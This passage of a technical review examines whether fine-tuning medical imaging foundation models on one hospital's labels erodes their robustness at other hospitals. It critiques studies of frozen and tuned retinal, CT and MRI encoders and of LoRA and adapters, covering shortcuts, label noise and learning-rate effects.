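| Accuracy on referral | 0% | 29% |

Freezing compares much better with full fine-tuning on external images than on internal ones, so an internal test alone would overstate the advantage of full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning still did better in most of the external comparisons on every measure. By AUROC, it reduced robustness in 19 of the 48 cases.

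The choice of encoder seems to explain much of this split. Zoellin and colleagues ranked all eight models (four encoders, each frozen and tuned) in each external test. By AUROC, the tuned RETFound was in the top two in 9 of 12 tests and the frozen RETFound in none, so the frozen version beat the tuned one in at most 3 tests. At least 16 of the 19 wins for freezing therefore came from the other three encoders, which means freezing won at least 16 of their 36 comparisons (44%). DINOv2 showed the opposite pattern to RETFound, with its frozen version in the top two 6 times and its tuned version twice.

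Frozen DINOv2 also beat frozen RETFound in every experiment in the paper. RETFound, whose frozen features were weaker, gained more from tuning, which fits feature distortion theory. But RETFound may instead have gained more because it had better settings for full fine-tuning. Zoellin and colleagues used the settings its developers recommended, and chose their own settings for the other three models.

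Counting wins also gives a loss of 0.001 the same weight as a loss of 0.1. Each external result comes from a single training run, and Zoellin and colleagues sensibly ran no significance tests on them. The 48 comparisons involve only 16 pairs of trained models, each tested on three datasets, so one bad run could change three results. The researchers stopped training at the best internal kappa, which may be part of why full fine-tuning did better externally on kappa than on AUROC.

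When the models were trained on all four datasets together, full fine-tuning beat freezing on kappa in every case, but all the test images came from datasets also used for training. The result supports pooling labels where hospitals can do so, but it doesn't show how the pooled models would perform at a fifth site.

### RETFound-Green

Engelmann and Bernabeu built a smaller encoder, RETFound-Green, by further training a small version of DINOv2 on 75,000 public fundus photographs. They ran two experiments, neither of which tests whether fine-tuning reduces robustness, although together they appear to.

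In the first study, researchers fitted linear probes for diabetic retinopathy on one of three datasets (IDRiD from India, BRSET from Brazil or Messidor-2 from France) and tested them on the other two. The datasets use the same grading scale, but their images came from cameras made by four manufacturers. The researchers ran every comparison involving BRSET twice, once with all its patients and once with only those who had diabetes, because screening programmes often invite only people with diabetes.

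RETFound-Green had 41 statistically significant wins, compared with 17 for DERETFound, a variant trained partly on synthetic images, and 6 for the original RETFound. All three encoders stayed frozen, so the experiment compares pretraining methods and does not measure the effect of tuning. The results show that the choice of frozen encoder can consistently affect performance at a new site.

The number of significant wins, however, overstates how certain the results are. Engelmann and Bernabeu ran their significance test across 100 random resamples of each test set. Resampling the same photographs doesn't add patients, and with enough resamples almost any difference would become significant. The counts are better read as showing how often each encoder performed better.

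The second experiment compared a fully tuned RETFound with a linear probe on RETFound-Green, using internal data only. Engelmann and Bernabeu took the tuned models that RETFound's developers had released for three datasets and kept the same split between training and test images. The probe had 11 significant wins and the tuned models had 9, so the two were about level, even though the probe trains only 385 weights for a yes-or-no task and full tuning adjusted about 303 million.

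This is a good practical reason to try a probe first, since fitting one takes seconds on a laptop. But the two models differ in encoder and pretraining as well as tuning, and RETFound-Green also receives higher-resolution images, 392 pixels wide instead of 224.

The same problem would affect a comparison in segmentation, where a model outlines a structure such as the optic disc. Suppose a frozen RETFound encoder with trainable segmentation layers beat nnU-Net, a standard segmentation network, at a new hospital. If nnU-Net had been trained from scratch, it would have had no pretrained features to damage, so RETFound's advantage could come entirely from its pretraining. Only a comparison with a fully tuned RETFound that has the same segmentation layers could isolate the effect of freezing.

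### Frozen and tuned RETFound in the VOLMO study

In *VOLMO*, Qin, Chung and colleagues (2026) tested the same encoder, RETFound, both frozen and fully tuned, as a baseline for the ophthalmology language model they were building. Across 12 eye conditions and signs, the frozen version had an average F1 of 80.9 and the tuned version 78.2. The test images came from the standard test splits of the datasets used for training, so this internal comparison can't show a loss of robustness on other datasets.

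Full fine-tuning usually won internal comparisons in the experiments by Zoellin and colleagues, so its loss in an internal comparison in this study is odd. A few failed training runs could explain it. The average difference of 2.7 points across 12 conditions amounts to about 32 points in total. In this study, a model that gave almost every image the same answer scored about 33, as two of the untuned language models did on haemorrhage. The frozen RETFound scored 79.4 on haemorrhage, so if the tuned version had failed this way on that condition alone, it would have scored about 46 points lower, more than the entire deficit. The averages don't show whether training failed like this or the tuned model did slightly worse on every condition.

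Qin and colleagues used only the frozen version in their main comparisons, including an external test on photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers. The table shows how the frozen version and their own model, VOLMO-2B, performed on diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration (AMD), which damages central vision.

| Model | AMD F1, internal | AMD F1, UK Biobank | Retinopathy F1, internal | Retinopathy F1, UK Biobank |
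|---|---|---|---|---|
| RETFound, frozen | 87.9 | 46.4 | 84.9 | 53.4 |
| VOLMO-2B | 90.3 | 64.6 | 92.3 | 49.9 |

Both models lost at least 25 points on both diseases, although neither had its vision encoder tuned. In VOLMO-2B, Qin and colleagues trained only the language model and the layers connecting it to the encoder. Some of the loss may come from differences in how common or severe the diseases were, and the external scores have standard deviations of about 9 or 10 points. Even so, losses this large show that freezing the encoder doesn't guarantee robustness on retinal images either. A fully tuned RETFound might have done better or worse on the same photographs. Qin and colleagues chose the frozen version by its internal score, so they could have discarded the one that was better externally.

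### Adding layers to prevent forgetting

Block expansion is an attempt to teach an encoder about a new kind of image without overwriting what it already knows. Zoellin and colleagues applied it to DINOv2, which passes an image through 12 blocks in sequence. Each block adds a correction to its input, which in simplified form is

output = *x* + *g*(*x*),

where *x* is the input and *g* is the computation inside the block. They copied three of the blocks, inserted the copies into the network, and set the final weights of each copy's computation to zero. At that point *g*(*x*) = 0 in the new blocks, so they pass their input on unchanged and the larger network gives exactly the same features as the original. Zoellin and colleagues then trained only the new blocks on fundus photographs without labels and kept the original 12 frozen. The result is BE DINORET, with 107 million weights. For DINORET,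 they trained all 12 original blocks on the same kind of photographs and added none.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the models on everyday photographs, the kind of image DINOv2 was originally trained on. They classified each image in ImageNet's validation set by finding the 20 images with the most similar features. DINOv2 was right 82.1% of the time, DINORET 80.0% and BE DINORET 82.1%. The paper labels these figures top-5 accuracy and a higher set top-1, but the labels must be swapped, because a model can't be right more often with one guess than with five. Block expansion therefore prevented a loss of about 2 points on everyday photographs.

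Zoellin and colleagues suggest that the method could let a hospital adapt a model to its own patients without making it worse for others. Their forgetting test doesn't support that directly, because recognising dogs and cars is a different task from grading retinas at another clinic. The external tests are more relevant, and BE DINORET, the model that forgot less, did not do better than DINORET on them. By AUROC, BE DINORET, whether frozen or tuned, was among the best two models in 1 of the 12 tests, while DINORET was in 6. By kappa, the counts were 5 and 9.

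When Zoellin and colleagues trained on one dataset's retinopathy labels, the step most relevant here, they either froze all of BE DINORET or trained all of it, including the 12 blocks they had kept frozen earlier. Testing whether block expansion prevents erosion would require keeping those 12 blocks frozen during this step too, training only the added blocks and the head on one clinic's labels, and comparing the result with a probe and full fine-tuning at other clinics.

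## Chest X-ray, CT and brain MRI models tested at other hospitals

Zoellin and colleagues compared frozen and fully tuned encoders on the same external retinal photographs. The main radiology experiments each test only one kind of model at another hospital, either a tuned model or a classifier on a frozen encoder, so they can't directly show whether fine-tuning erodes robustness. They show how much accuracy each kind loses and how much of that loss local labels can recover. On chest CT, freezing the encoder gave surprisingly little protection against the loss of accuracy.

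### Pretraining gains that survive full fine-tuning

*Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, a 2022 preprint later published in a journal, reported an early large test using REMEDIS, Google's three-stage training recipe. A convolutional network first learns from labelled everyday photographs. It then trains on unlabelled medical images, learning to produce similar features for two altered copies of the same image and different features for different images. Finally, the whole network is fine-tuned on labels from one clinical setting.

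The study compared REMEDIS with two baselines that skipped the middle stage. The stronger baseline was pretrained on JFT-300M, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and the other on ImageNet. The study tested every fine-tuned model in a new clinical setting without retraining it. REMEDIS outperformed the stronger baseline by up to 10.7%.

That figure is a relative gain from a pathology task. In detecting cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, external AUROC rose from 0.791 to 0.876. The training slides came from breast cancer patients and the external slides from colorectal cancer patients, so the cancer type differed as well as the hospital. The equivalent gains in radiology were 1.7% for chest X-rays and 2.0% for mammograms.

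The chest X-ray models were trained on Stanford's CheXpert collection to detect five findings, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. The external images came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland. The mammography models were trained on data from British patients to predict which women would have biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The external cases came from a hospital in Chicago. The last column of the table gives AUROC after further fine-tuning on all the training labels from the new setting.

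| Task | Pretraining | Internal | External, no retraining | External, retrained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | ImageNet | 0.818 | 0.786 | 0.812 |
| Chest X-ray | JFT-300M | 0.816 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Chest X-ray | REMEDIS | 0.833 | 0.798 | 0.835 |
| Mammography | ImageNet | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.727 |
| Mammography | JFT-300M | 0.869 | 0.711 | 0.734 |
| Mammography | REMEDIS | 0.870 | 0.725 | 0.750 |

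On chest X-rays, REMEDIS led the JFT baseline by 0.017 at Stanford and by 0.013 at the NIH, about three-quarters as much. On mammograms, it led by only 0.001 on British cases but by 0.014 on cases from Chicago. REMEDIS led at both external sites, the NIH and Chicago, so full fine-tuning did not erase everything that the medical pretraining added.

The results show which starting point is best for fine-tuning, but not whether fine-tuning was harmless. All the models in the table were fully fine-tuned, and the main comparison includes no frozen versions. If fine-tuning had lowered every model's score at the new hospital by 0.05, REMEDIS would still have finished first by the same margin.

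### How much of the drop comes from the model

The last column also helps explain why scores dropped at other hospitals. On chest X-rays, retraining REMEDIS on NIH labels raised its score there from 0.798 to 0.835, slightly above its score at Stanford. So the NIH images were no harder to classify for a model trained on them, and the whole drop of 0.035 seems to come from fitting the model to Stanford's images and labels.

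The result was very different in mammography, where REMEDIS lost 0.145 between Britain and Chicago, and retraining on the American cases recovered only 0.025 of that, about a sixth. The American cases may have been harder to predict, or there may have been too few of them to train on. Either way, blaming the whole drop on fine-tuning with British data would greatly overestimate the damage.

Retraining changed the head and the encoder together, so neither result shows which of them had caused the problem. Retraining to the lower end of radiologists' performance on the NIH images took 1,179 local X-rays for REMEDIS, 2,630 for the JFT baseline and 11,959 for the ImageNet baseline.

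### Head CT models tuned in New York

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, tested whether a hospital should tune a model on its own labels or use one tuned elsewhere. They pretrained a 3D vision transformer on 361,663 unlabelled head CT scans from the New York hospital system NYU Langone. They then tuned it separately for ten conditions, including brain tumours, dementia and several kinds of bleeding, with 217,109 labelled scans available from the same system.

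The NYU-tuned models had an average AUROC of 0.852 on held-out NYU scans, compared with 0.734 for the same architecture trained from scratch. Zhu and colleagues also tested the tuned models unchanged on three other datasets and reported similar scores. As an alternative, they tuned the original pretrained encoder on each dataset's own training scans.

| External dataset | Source | Total scans | Better model |
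|---|---|---|---|
| NYU Long Island | A formerly separate hospital, now part of the NYU system | 22,158 | Tuned locally |
| RSNA | Four institutions in the United States, Canada and Brazil | 10,579 | Tuned locally |
| CQ500 | Several centres in India | 1,585 | Tuned at NYU |

On CQ500, where the locally tuned model had only 1,120 training scans, the NYU-tuned model did better, especially on epidural and subdural haemorrhage (bleeding just outside or just beneath the brain's tough outer membrane). Both conditions had few positive cases compared with negative ones. The 1,120 scans came from a smaller number of examinations, because Zhu and colleagues included versions of the same examination with different slice thicknesses.

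The local models had less training as well as fewer labels. Each tuning pass used 5,000 scans for NYU and 500 for CQ500, with at most ten passes for each model. An NYU model could therefore process up to 50,000 scans, most of them different, and a CQ500 model at most 5,000, with many repeats.

The number of labels alone probably doesn't explain the result. On RSNA, tuning with 256 positive and 256 negative scans worked almost as well as tuning with the full training set, and 16 scans were enough for an AUROC above 0.90 on bleeding in the brain's fluid-filled chambers. A small local set can apparently work if it includes enough positive cases. For a rare condition at a small hospital, a model tuned elsewhere may be the better choice.

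This is encouraging for models tuned at one institution, since the NYU model beat one tuned on Indian scans even when tested in India. Any damage from tuning on NYU data was smaller than the advantage of having more labels. The damage could still have been substantial, but its size is unknown because nobody reports how a linear probe trained on the same NYU labels would have scored on CQ500.

Zhu and colleagues compared probing with full fine-tuning, but apparently only within each dataset. Full fine-tuning was best in most cases, but probing came close for many conditions, particularly on small or unbalanced datasets. For those conditions, even a modest extra loss from full fine-tuning at another hospital would mean that it had eroded robustness. It is also somewhat unclear whether the main results are for fine-tuned models. Most of the paper describes them that way, but one sentence in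 the methods section says that the figure with the main results shows linear probing.

### Noisy labels can hide a drop

The similar internal and external scores may not mean that the NYU models are robust, because the labels were of different quality. NYU's labels came from diagnosis codes and medication records, while radiologists labelled RSNA and CQ500 from the images.

Mislabelled scans lower a measured AUROC even when the model is right about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a true AUROC of 0.95, but one in ten of the scans labelled as diseased are actually healthy. When a comparison involves one of those scans, the model is comparing two healthy people, so it will rank the "diseased" one higher only about half the time. The measured AUROC is then

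0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

If the same model had a true AUROC of 0.905 at a hospital with perfect labels, the two scores would match and would not show its drop of 0.045. Zhu and colleagues recognise that label noise lowers the internal scores, but the same noise also weakens their claim that similar scores show robust generalisation.

Epidural haemorrhage shows how poor the codes could be. One radiologist reviewed 891 NYU scans, and the published rates imply that 7 showed the condition. The codes identified 1 of the 7 and wrongly marked about 65 other scans. The reviewed sample seems to contain an unusually high share of scans with the code, so the error rate may not apply to the full training set. Even so, it is surprising that a model tuned on these labels beat one tuned on radiologists' labels from CQ500. The codes may have marked patients with other kinds of bleeding or head injury,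 whose scans resemble epidural haemorrhage enough for the model to rank most CQ500 cases correctly.

The Long Island comparison mostly avoids this problem because both hospitals used the same kind of codes. Local tuning gave better results there, which suggests that the NYU models had lost some performance at the other hospital. But local tuning could also have benefited from information specific to Long Island's patients.

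### Scanner shortcuts in head CT

The NYU scans came from Siemens and Toshiba machines, and all ten conditions were more common among patients scanned on a Toshiba. The pretrained encoder's features partly separated the two manufacturers before any tuning. A model could therefore use the manufacturer as a shortcut, raising the predicted risk of every Toshiba patient and becoming more accurate at NYU without using any information about the brain.

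Zhu and colleagues found that the tuned models performed about equally well on the two manufacturers' scans and took this as a sign of robustness. But calculating AUROC separately for each manufacturer can't show whether a model uses the manufacturer as a shortcut. If a model adds 0.2 to every Toshiba patient's score, those patients stay in the same order, so their AUROC doesn't change.

The damage appears only when patients scanned on different machines are ranked together. For example, if a healthy patient scanned on a Toshiba machine would score 0.5 without the shortcut and a sick patient scanned on a Siemens machine scores 0.6, the shortcut's extra 0.2 raises the healthy patient to 0.7, above the sick one. At NYU, the extra points may still help overall, because patients scanned on Toshiba machines are more likely to be ill. At a hospital where the machine is unrelated to illness, they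 can only add errors. A better check would apply one threshold to all patients and compare false alarms among healthy people scanned on each machine.

Balancing the training data by disease, as Zhu and colleagues did, doesn't stop a model from using the scanner's manufacturer as a shortcut to predict disease. A training set with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients can still have more Toshiba scans among the sick. Freezing the encoder doesn't remove the shortcut either, since the encoder's features already partly reveal the manufacturer. The reported test could not have detected the NYU models using this shortcut, but that doesn't show that they used it.

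A model can also use a patient's identity as a shortcut. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging*, point out that a brain scan contains enough individual anatomy to act almost like a fingerprint. Some earlier studies kept later scans for testing but allowed the same patients to appear in both the training and test sets. A model could then match a test scan to a patient in the training set and repeat that patient's diagnosis. That would raise its internal score but not its external one, exaggerating the drop in performance at another hospital. Huang and colleagues avoided this by putting all of a patient's scans in the same set.

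### Brain MRI models moved between cohorts

Huang and colleagues built Neuro-JEPA, an encoder for three common types of brain MRI. They pretrained it on 1.55 million scans from NYU Langone by hiding parts of each scan and training the network to predict the features of the hidden parts. They then tuned it on one group of patients and tested it on another without further adaptation.

In one test, they tuned it on data from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC) to recognise Alzheimer's disease and to predict whether a patient's brain contained deposits of the protein amyloid, then tested it on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). In another, they tuned it on scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to detect haematomas (collections of blood) and tested it on NYU scans. They report "no substantial degradation" in most of these external tests.

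This is a good sign for tuned models, but the tests are in some ways easier than moving from one hospital to another. NACC combines data from more than 40 US research centres, so a model tuned on it has trained on scans from many sites. ADNI also covers many North American centres, and some centres may have contributed to both collections.

Fine-tuning in Boston and testing in New York is closer to the single-hospital case, but the encoder was pretrained on scans from NYU, the same hospital system used for testing. It had already learned from NYU's scanners and patient population, though not from the test patients. Fine-tuning on NYU labels and testing on Boston scans would show whether the model could handle a hospital that was new to both the encoder and the head.

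Some datasets were also too small to rule out a moderate drop in performance. For amyloid, NACC had only 182 labelled T1-weighted scans, and Huang and colleagues used 60% of each dataset for training. ADNI had 167 such scans, 78 of them positive. Even if all 167 were used for testing, an AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82. The Alzheimer's diagnosis task had far more data, with 4,994 T1-weighted scans in NACC, so a stable score there is stronger evidence against a drop.

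It is also hard to tell how much of the encoder Huang and colleagues fine-tuned. They call the method full fine-tuning in one place and "full fine-tuning on attentive layers" in another. The second phrase could mean they trained only the attention layers.

Neuro-JEPA's results suggest that pretraining can favour one hospital even when every model is fine-tuned on local labels. On NYU Langone scans, its average AUROC was at least 5.3% higher than those of three rival encoders. At Massachusetts General Hospital, its lead over the closest rival was only 1.6%. Huang and colleagues see this as a limitation of pretraining on one health system. Differences in labelling may explain part of the smaller lead, because NYU's labels came from diagnosis codes, while a language model derived Massachusetts General's from radiology reports.

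The three rivals also failed to consistently beat a simple convolutional network that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch for each task on the public datasets. Neuro-JEPA beat it by 3.7% on average. Where pretraining adds so little even on internal tests, there is little benefit for fine-tuning to reduce.

### Frozen chest CT encoders that transferred poorly

*DALE-CT* (Damron, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chest CT encoders on two collections, CT-RATE and RAD-ChestCT. Five encoders process a scan as two-dimensional slices, and four as a three-dimensional volume. The researchers combined each encoder's features across a scan by taking their average, their maximum or a learned weighted average. A linear layer then scored the scan for 18 abnormalities.

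They trained this classifier on 4,942 CT-RATE scans and tested it on 992 others. They then applied it unchanged to 360 scans from RAD-ChestCT, and also trained a new classifier on other RAD-ChestCT scans and tested it on the same 360. The paper labels these two external conditions "Frozen" and "Retrained". The labels refer only to the classifier, as the encoder was frozen in both.

| Encoder | Type | CT-RATE | RAD-ChestCT, old classifier | RAD-ChestCT, new classifier |
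|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALE-CT-0 | 2D | 0.806 | 0.595 | 0.748 |
| DALE-CT-0-L | 2D | 0.816 | 0.628 | 0.757 |
| DALE-CT-1S-v2 | 2D | 0.810 | 0.628 | 0.733 |
| DALE-CT-2S | 2D | 0.825 | 0.625 | 0.739 |
| Finetuned DINOv2 | 2D | 0.795 | 0.625 | 0.755 |
| COLIPRI-CRM | 3D | 0.848 | 0.747 | 0.798 |
| Merlin | 3D | 0.781 | 0.657 | 0.718 |
| CT-FM | 3D | 0.767 | 0.572 | 0.727 |
| CT-CLIP | 3D | 0.604 | 0.512 | 0.580 |

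For "Finetuned DINOv2", Damron and colleagues took an encoder pretrained on everyday photographs and continued its self-supervised pretraining on CT slices. The name is misleading because they did not tune the encoder to make diagnoses.

Scores for all five 2D encoders fell by 0.17 to 0.21, from about 0.8 to around 0.6, when the old classifier was applied to the new collection. Feature distortion can't explain these losses because the models were essentially linear probes. As with UNI's change of scanner, freezing the encoder did not prevent the classifier's performance from dropping on new data.

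The head may have relied on patterns that correlate with disease only in CT-RATE. A badly placed threshold can't explain the drop in AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Different spacing between slices is also an unlikely cause. In a separate test on CT-RATE with smaller encoders, Damron and colleagues kept only one slice in eight, and the area under the precision–recall curve fell by less than 0.002.

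These results still don't show that full fine-tuning is better than a probe, because Damron and colleagues never fine-tuned an encoder on CT-RATE diagnoses and then tested it on RAD-ChestCT.

### Was the classifier or the encoder at fault?

Damron and colleagues attribute the low scores to "classifier misalignment" rather than to the quality of the features. The 2D encoders had lost 0.190 on average, and replacing the classifier without changing the features recovered 0.126 of that, about two-thirds. The features clearly contained the information needed to recognise disease in RAD-ChestCT.

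The encoder also affects how well a classifier transfers. COLIPRI-CRM, a 3D encoder pretrained partly on radiology reports, went through the same procedure and scored 0.747 with its old classifier, about as high as the 2D encoders scored after retraining. Its features must have related to disease in a more similar way across the two collections. The 3D design alone doesn't explain this, since CT-FM is also 3D and its score fell by 0.195.

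If the two collections define an abnormality differently, the new classifier may have recovered some of the accuracy by learning the local definition as well as correcting for different scanners.

Good performance after refitting the head would also not show that full fine-tuning had done no damage. In the two-number network described earlier, the fully fine-tuned model predicted 0.94 for the second hospital's image, where the correct answer was 2. If we keep the tuned encoder and refit only the head on that image, the head weight becomes 2 ÷ 0.707 = 2.83 and the prediction is correct. Fine-tuning caused the error, but the encoder would still pass the test that Damron and colleagues used, because its response to the second hospital's image never changed.

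The refitted head would then be wrong at the first hospital, where the model would predict 2.83 × 1.51 = 4.27 instead of 2. One practical solution is for hospitals to share an encoder and each fit their own head. This works even with some feature distortion if each hospital has enough labels, but it doesn't produce a single model that is accurate everywhere.

### Training an encoder on one collection's labels

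Comparing two encoders, DALE-CT-1S-v2 and DALE-CT-2S, gives a rough test of what happens when labels from one collection are used to train the encoder itself. During pretraining, both learned to predict which anatomical structures appeared in each part of a slice. DALE-CT-2S also learned to predict 14 kinds of lung abnormality, which experts had outlined on 3,142 CT-RATE scans. The two encoders had the same architecture and processed the same number of images.

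The abnormality labels raised AUROC by 0.015 on the internal dataset, CT-RATE. On the external dataset, RAD-ChestCT, they lowered it by 0.003 with the old classifier and raised it by 0.006 with a new one. The internal gain mostly didn't transfer, but external performance didn't clearly drop. The confidence intervals extend about 0.02 either side of each external score, so these small differences could easily be due to chance.

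Damron and colleagues suggest that specific training targets may make an encoder specialise in the collection it was trained on. They point out that, with new classifiers, DALE-CT-2S scored lower than DALE-CT-0, which was trained on neither anatomy nor abnormality labels (0.739 versus 0.748). With the old classifiers, however, DALE-CT-2S scored higher (0.625 versus 0.595). The intervals overlap in both comparisons, so the evidence for specialisation is weak.

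## Whether LoRA and adapters preserve robustness better than full fine-tuning

Parameter-efficient tuning is a compromise between freezing an encoder and training all of it. LoRA usually beat full fine-tuning on external data in the pathology benchmark by Lee and colleagues, and it beat linear probing on unseen tumour types in the study by Ammeling and colleagues. The rankings differ in other studies, and in one, LoRA lost nearly twice as much accuracy as full fine-tuning when image quality fell. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how well the researchers trained each method.

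### How LoRA and adapters work

A typical layer in a neural network multiplies its input *x* by a matrix of weights, *W*. LoRA freezes *W* and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes

(*W* + *BA*)*x*.

If *W* is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 1,000,000 weights. At rank 8, LoRA trains only *B* (1,000 × 8) and *A* (8 × 1,000), which together have 16,000 weights, or 1.6% as many.

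*B* starts at zero, so the correction is zero and the model begins exactly as pretraining left it. *A* starts with random values, because if both matrices were zero, their gradients would also be zero and neither would change. Most software also scales *BA* by alpha divided by the rank. After training, the user can add the correction to *W* once, and the tuned model runs as fast as the original. The corrections are also small enough that a user can store many of them. *PACE-MoE* (2026), for example, describes a medical model with a separate LoRA correction for each of seven kinds of imaging.

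Researchers often apply LoRA to only some of a model's matrices. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, applied it to two matrices in each of the 12 blocks of the smallest DINOv2 encoder. Each matrix is 384 × 384, so at rank 4 LoRA trains 4 × (384 + 384) = 3,072 weights per matrix, or 73,728 across all 24. The whole model has about 22 million weights.

An adapter, inserted between existing layers, computes

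*x* + *U*σ(*Dx*),

where *D* shrinks the features to a short list, σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and *U* expands the list to its original length. With 1,000 features and a list of 8, *D* and *U* also hold 16,000 weights. The nonlinear step prevents the user from folding an adapter into the existing weights, so it adds a little computation every time the model runs. Most adapters learn the diagnostic task itself, though some researchers train them to make pathology features less sensitive to the scanner.

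### Does training fewer weights do less damage?

Full fine-tuning on a few hundred labelled images can push millions of weights towards quirks of one hospital's data. The case for LoRA is that training fewer weights leaves less room to memorise those quirks and should keep the encoder closer to its pretrained state.

However, the rank limits the number of independent directions in the correction, not its size. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose entries are all 5 has rank 1, so even a rank-1 LoRA correction could add 5 to every weight in a layer.

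In the earlier worked example of feature distortion, the harmful weight change also had rank 1, because the encoder was a single row of weights and any change to one row has rank 1. LoRA could make the same change. In a linear network, full fine-tuning doesn't alter the encoder's response to patterns that no training image contains, but LoRA could, because the random values in *A* mix the inputs together, so fitting one pattern changes the response to others.

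Kutlusan and Li tested how restrictive a low rank is. They took the change that full fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix of a polyp-outlining model and kept only its 32 strongest directions. This lowered the model's Dice score by at most 0.007 on any test set. (Dice is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas.) Full fine-tuning had made something close to a low-rank change, so limiting LoRA to rank 32 excluded little that affected performance.

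Kutlusan and Li also measured how far each method moved the encoder's features. LoRA moved them further than full fine-tuning in every block, for both polyp and skin images. This is largely because they used much lower learning rates for the early layers in full fine-tuning, but a single rate at every depth for LoRA. Their first analysis showed LoRA preserving the early blocks, as most people would expect, but it compared the two kinds of image at different ranks and sample sizes. The result reversed when they used the same rank and sample size for both.

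The review *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) likewise finds no consistent relationship between the number of weights trained and how well a model generalises.

### Three studies, three rankings

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, got the worst result for LoRA. They tuned MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, two medical versions of the Segment Anything Model, to outline skin lesions, bowel polyps, brain tumours, and the optic disc and cup in the eye. They then tested the models on the original images and on copies with 19 kinds of perturbation, including noise, blur and artefacts specific to one kind of scanner.

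The measure was IoU, the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. Perturbations lowered IoU by an average of 0.025 after full fine-tuning and 0.048 after LoRA. LoRA's loss grew from 0.028 under mild perturbations to 0.065 under severe ones.

In *MoPET*, Doerrich, Würtinger and colleagues (2026) compared full fine-tuning with four parameter-efficient methods and found that LoRA and BOFT, which changes a weight matrix by rotating it, held up best overall. They tuned three general-purpose encoders (CLIP, DINO and DINOv3) to classify images in 12 small medical datasets, then applied one random corruption to each test image. The other two methods were FourierFT, which builds its correction from a small set of frequencies, and AdaptFormer, a type of adapter. AdaptFormer had a median drop of 19.3 percentage points.

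The drops in accuracy don't follow the number of trained weights. FourierFT trained only about 1,400 weights and LoRA trained 296,000, yet FourierFT's accuracy fell more with every encoder. AdaptFormer trained 1.2 million and lost far more accuracy than full fine-tuning, which trained 86 million.

In an earlier study, *SURE-VQA*, Kahl, Erkan and colleagues (2024) found that no tuning method was consistently the most robust. They tested LLaVA-Med and the general-purpose LLaVA 1.6, which answer written questions about an image. They tuned both models fully, with LoRA, and with two methods that train even fewer weights. To measure robustness, they held back from training a group of patients, a kind of scan, a part of the body or a type of question, rather than corrupting images. What they held back usually affected robustness more than the tuning method did.

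The table compares full fine-tuning and LoRA in the three studies. The IoU rows are averages over five datasets and cover only the basic corruptions, such as noise and blur. The scores on corrupted images are the original scores minus the published drops. In the last two rows, the models were trained on CT and MRI, then tested on X-ray questions that had a fixed set of answers.

| Model and test | Full, original | Full, shifted | LoRA, original | LoRA, shifted |
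|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, corrupted images (IoU) | 0.910 | 0.889 | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| SAM-Med2D, corrupted images (IoU) | 0.896 | 0.877 | 0.767 | 0.716 |
| CLIP, corrupted images (accuracy) | 82.8% | 75.0% | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| DINO, corrupted images (accuracy) | 84.8% | 77.7% | 88.1% | 82.0% |
| DINOv3, corrupted images (accuracy) | 86.5% | 82.0% | 89.0% | 84.0% |
| LLaVA-Med, X-rays (accuracy) | 57% | 48% | 88% | 45% |
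| LLaVA 1.6, X-rays (accuracy) | 52% | 48% | 88% | 68% |

In six of the seven rows, the method that did better on the original images also did better on the shifted ones. The studies' conflicting results therefore largely reflect which method learned the task better in each study.

### Learning rates and other explanations

Cui and colleagues' comparison may have been unfair to LoRA. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every method. Full fine-tuning did well at that rate, but LoRA's average IoU on the original images was only 0.80, compared with 0.88 when they trained just the decoder, the part of the model that draws the outline. If they had trained the decoder along with LoRA, the result should have at least matched 0.88. They don't say whether they did, so the learning rate may have been too low for LoRA, or the decoder may have been left untrained.

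Doerrich and colleagues raised the learning rate for their parameter-efficient methods from 0.0001 to 0.001. LoRA did well, but AdaptFormer seems to have trained badly at that rate. With DINOv3, it averaged 82.2% on the original images of four datasets, compared with 90.2% for a linear probe. An adapter can match a probe by leaving the features unchanged, so the low score suggests that training failed, not that adapters in general are fragile. In experiments by Cui and colleagues, adapters in SAM-Med2D lost 0.029 under the basic corruptions, compared with 0.051 for LoRA.

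The best learning rate also depends on the model and the rank. Kahl and colleagues tested several combinations of learning rate and rank on LLaVA-Med, using SLAKE, a set of questions about radiology images. At a learning rate of 0.00003, accuracy on the fixed-choice questions stayed between 83% and 85% at every rank from 16 to 256. At 0.0003, it was 82% at rank 16, 73% at rank 32 and 51% at rank 64, and training failed completely at higher ranks. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a finding by Biderman and colleagues that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning in language models too.

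Kahl and colleagues describe no such search for full fine-tuning, and they ran it only once per setting, compared with three times for LoRA. Full fine-tuning often did worse than answering each question with its most common answer in the training set. On SLAKE, that rule would have been right 69% of the time on the original kinds of scan, while fully fine-tuned LLaVA-Med was right 57% of the time.

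A small drop can mislead when the model's original score was low. When the scans changed to X-rays, fully tuned LLaVA-Med lost 9 points and LoRA lost 43. Kahl and colleagues measure robustness as the shifted score divided by the original one, which gives 0.84 for full fine-tuning and 0.51 for LoRA. But the two methods scored within 3 points of each other on the X-rays, and full fine-tuning looked robust mainly because it had learned so little. With DINOv3 in the study by Doerrich and colleagues, full fine-tuning had a slightly smaller drop than LoRA (4.5 points against 5.0) but scored about 2 points lower after the shift.

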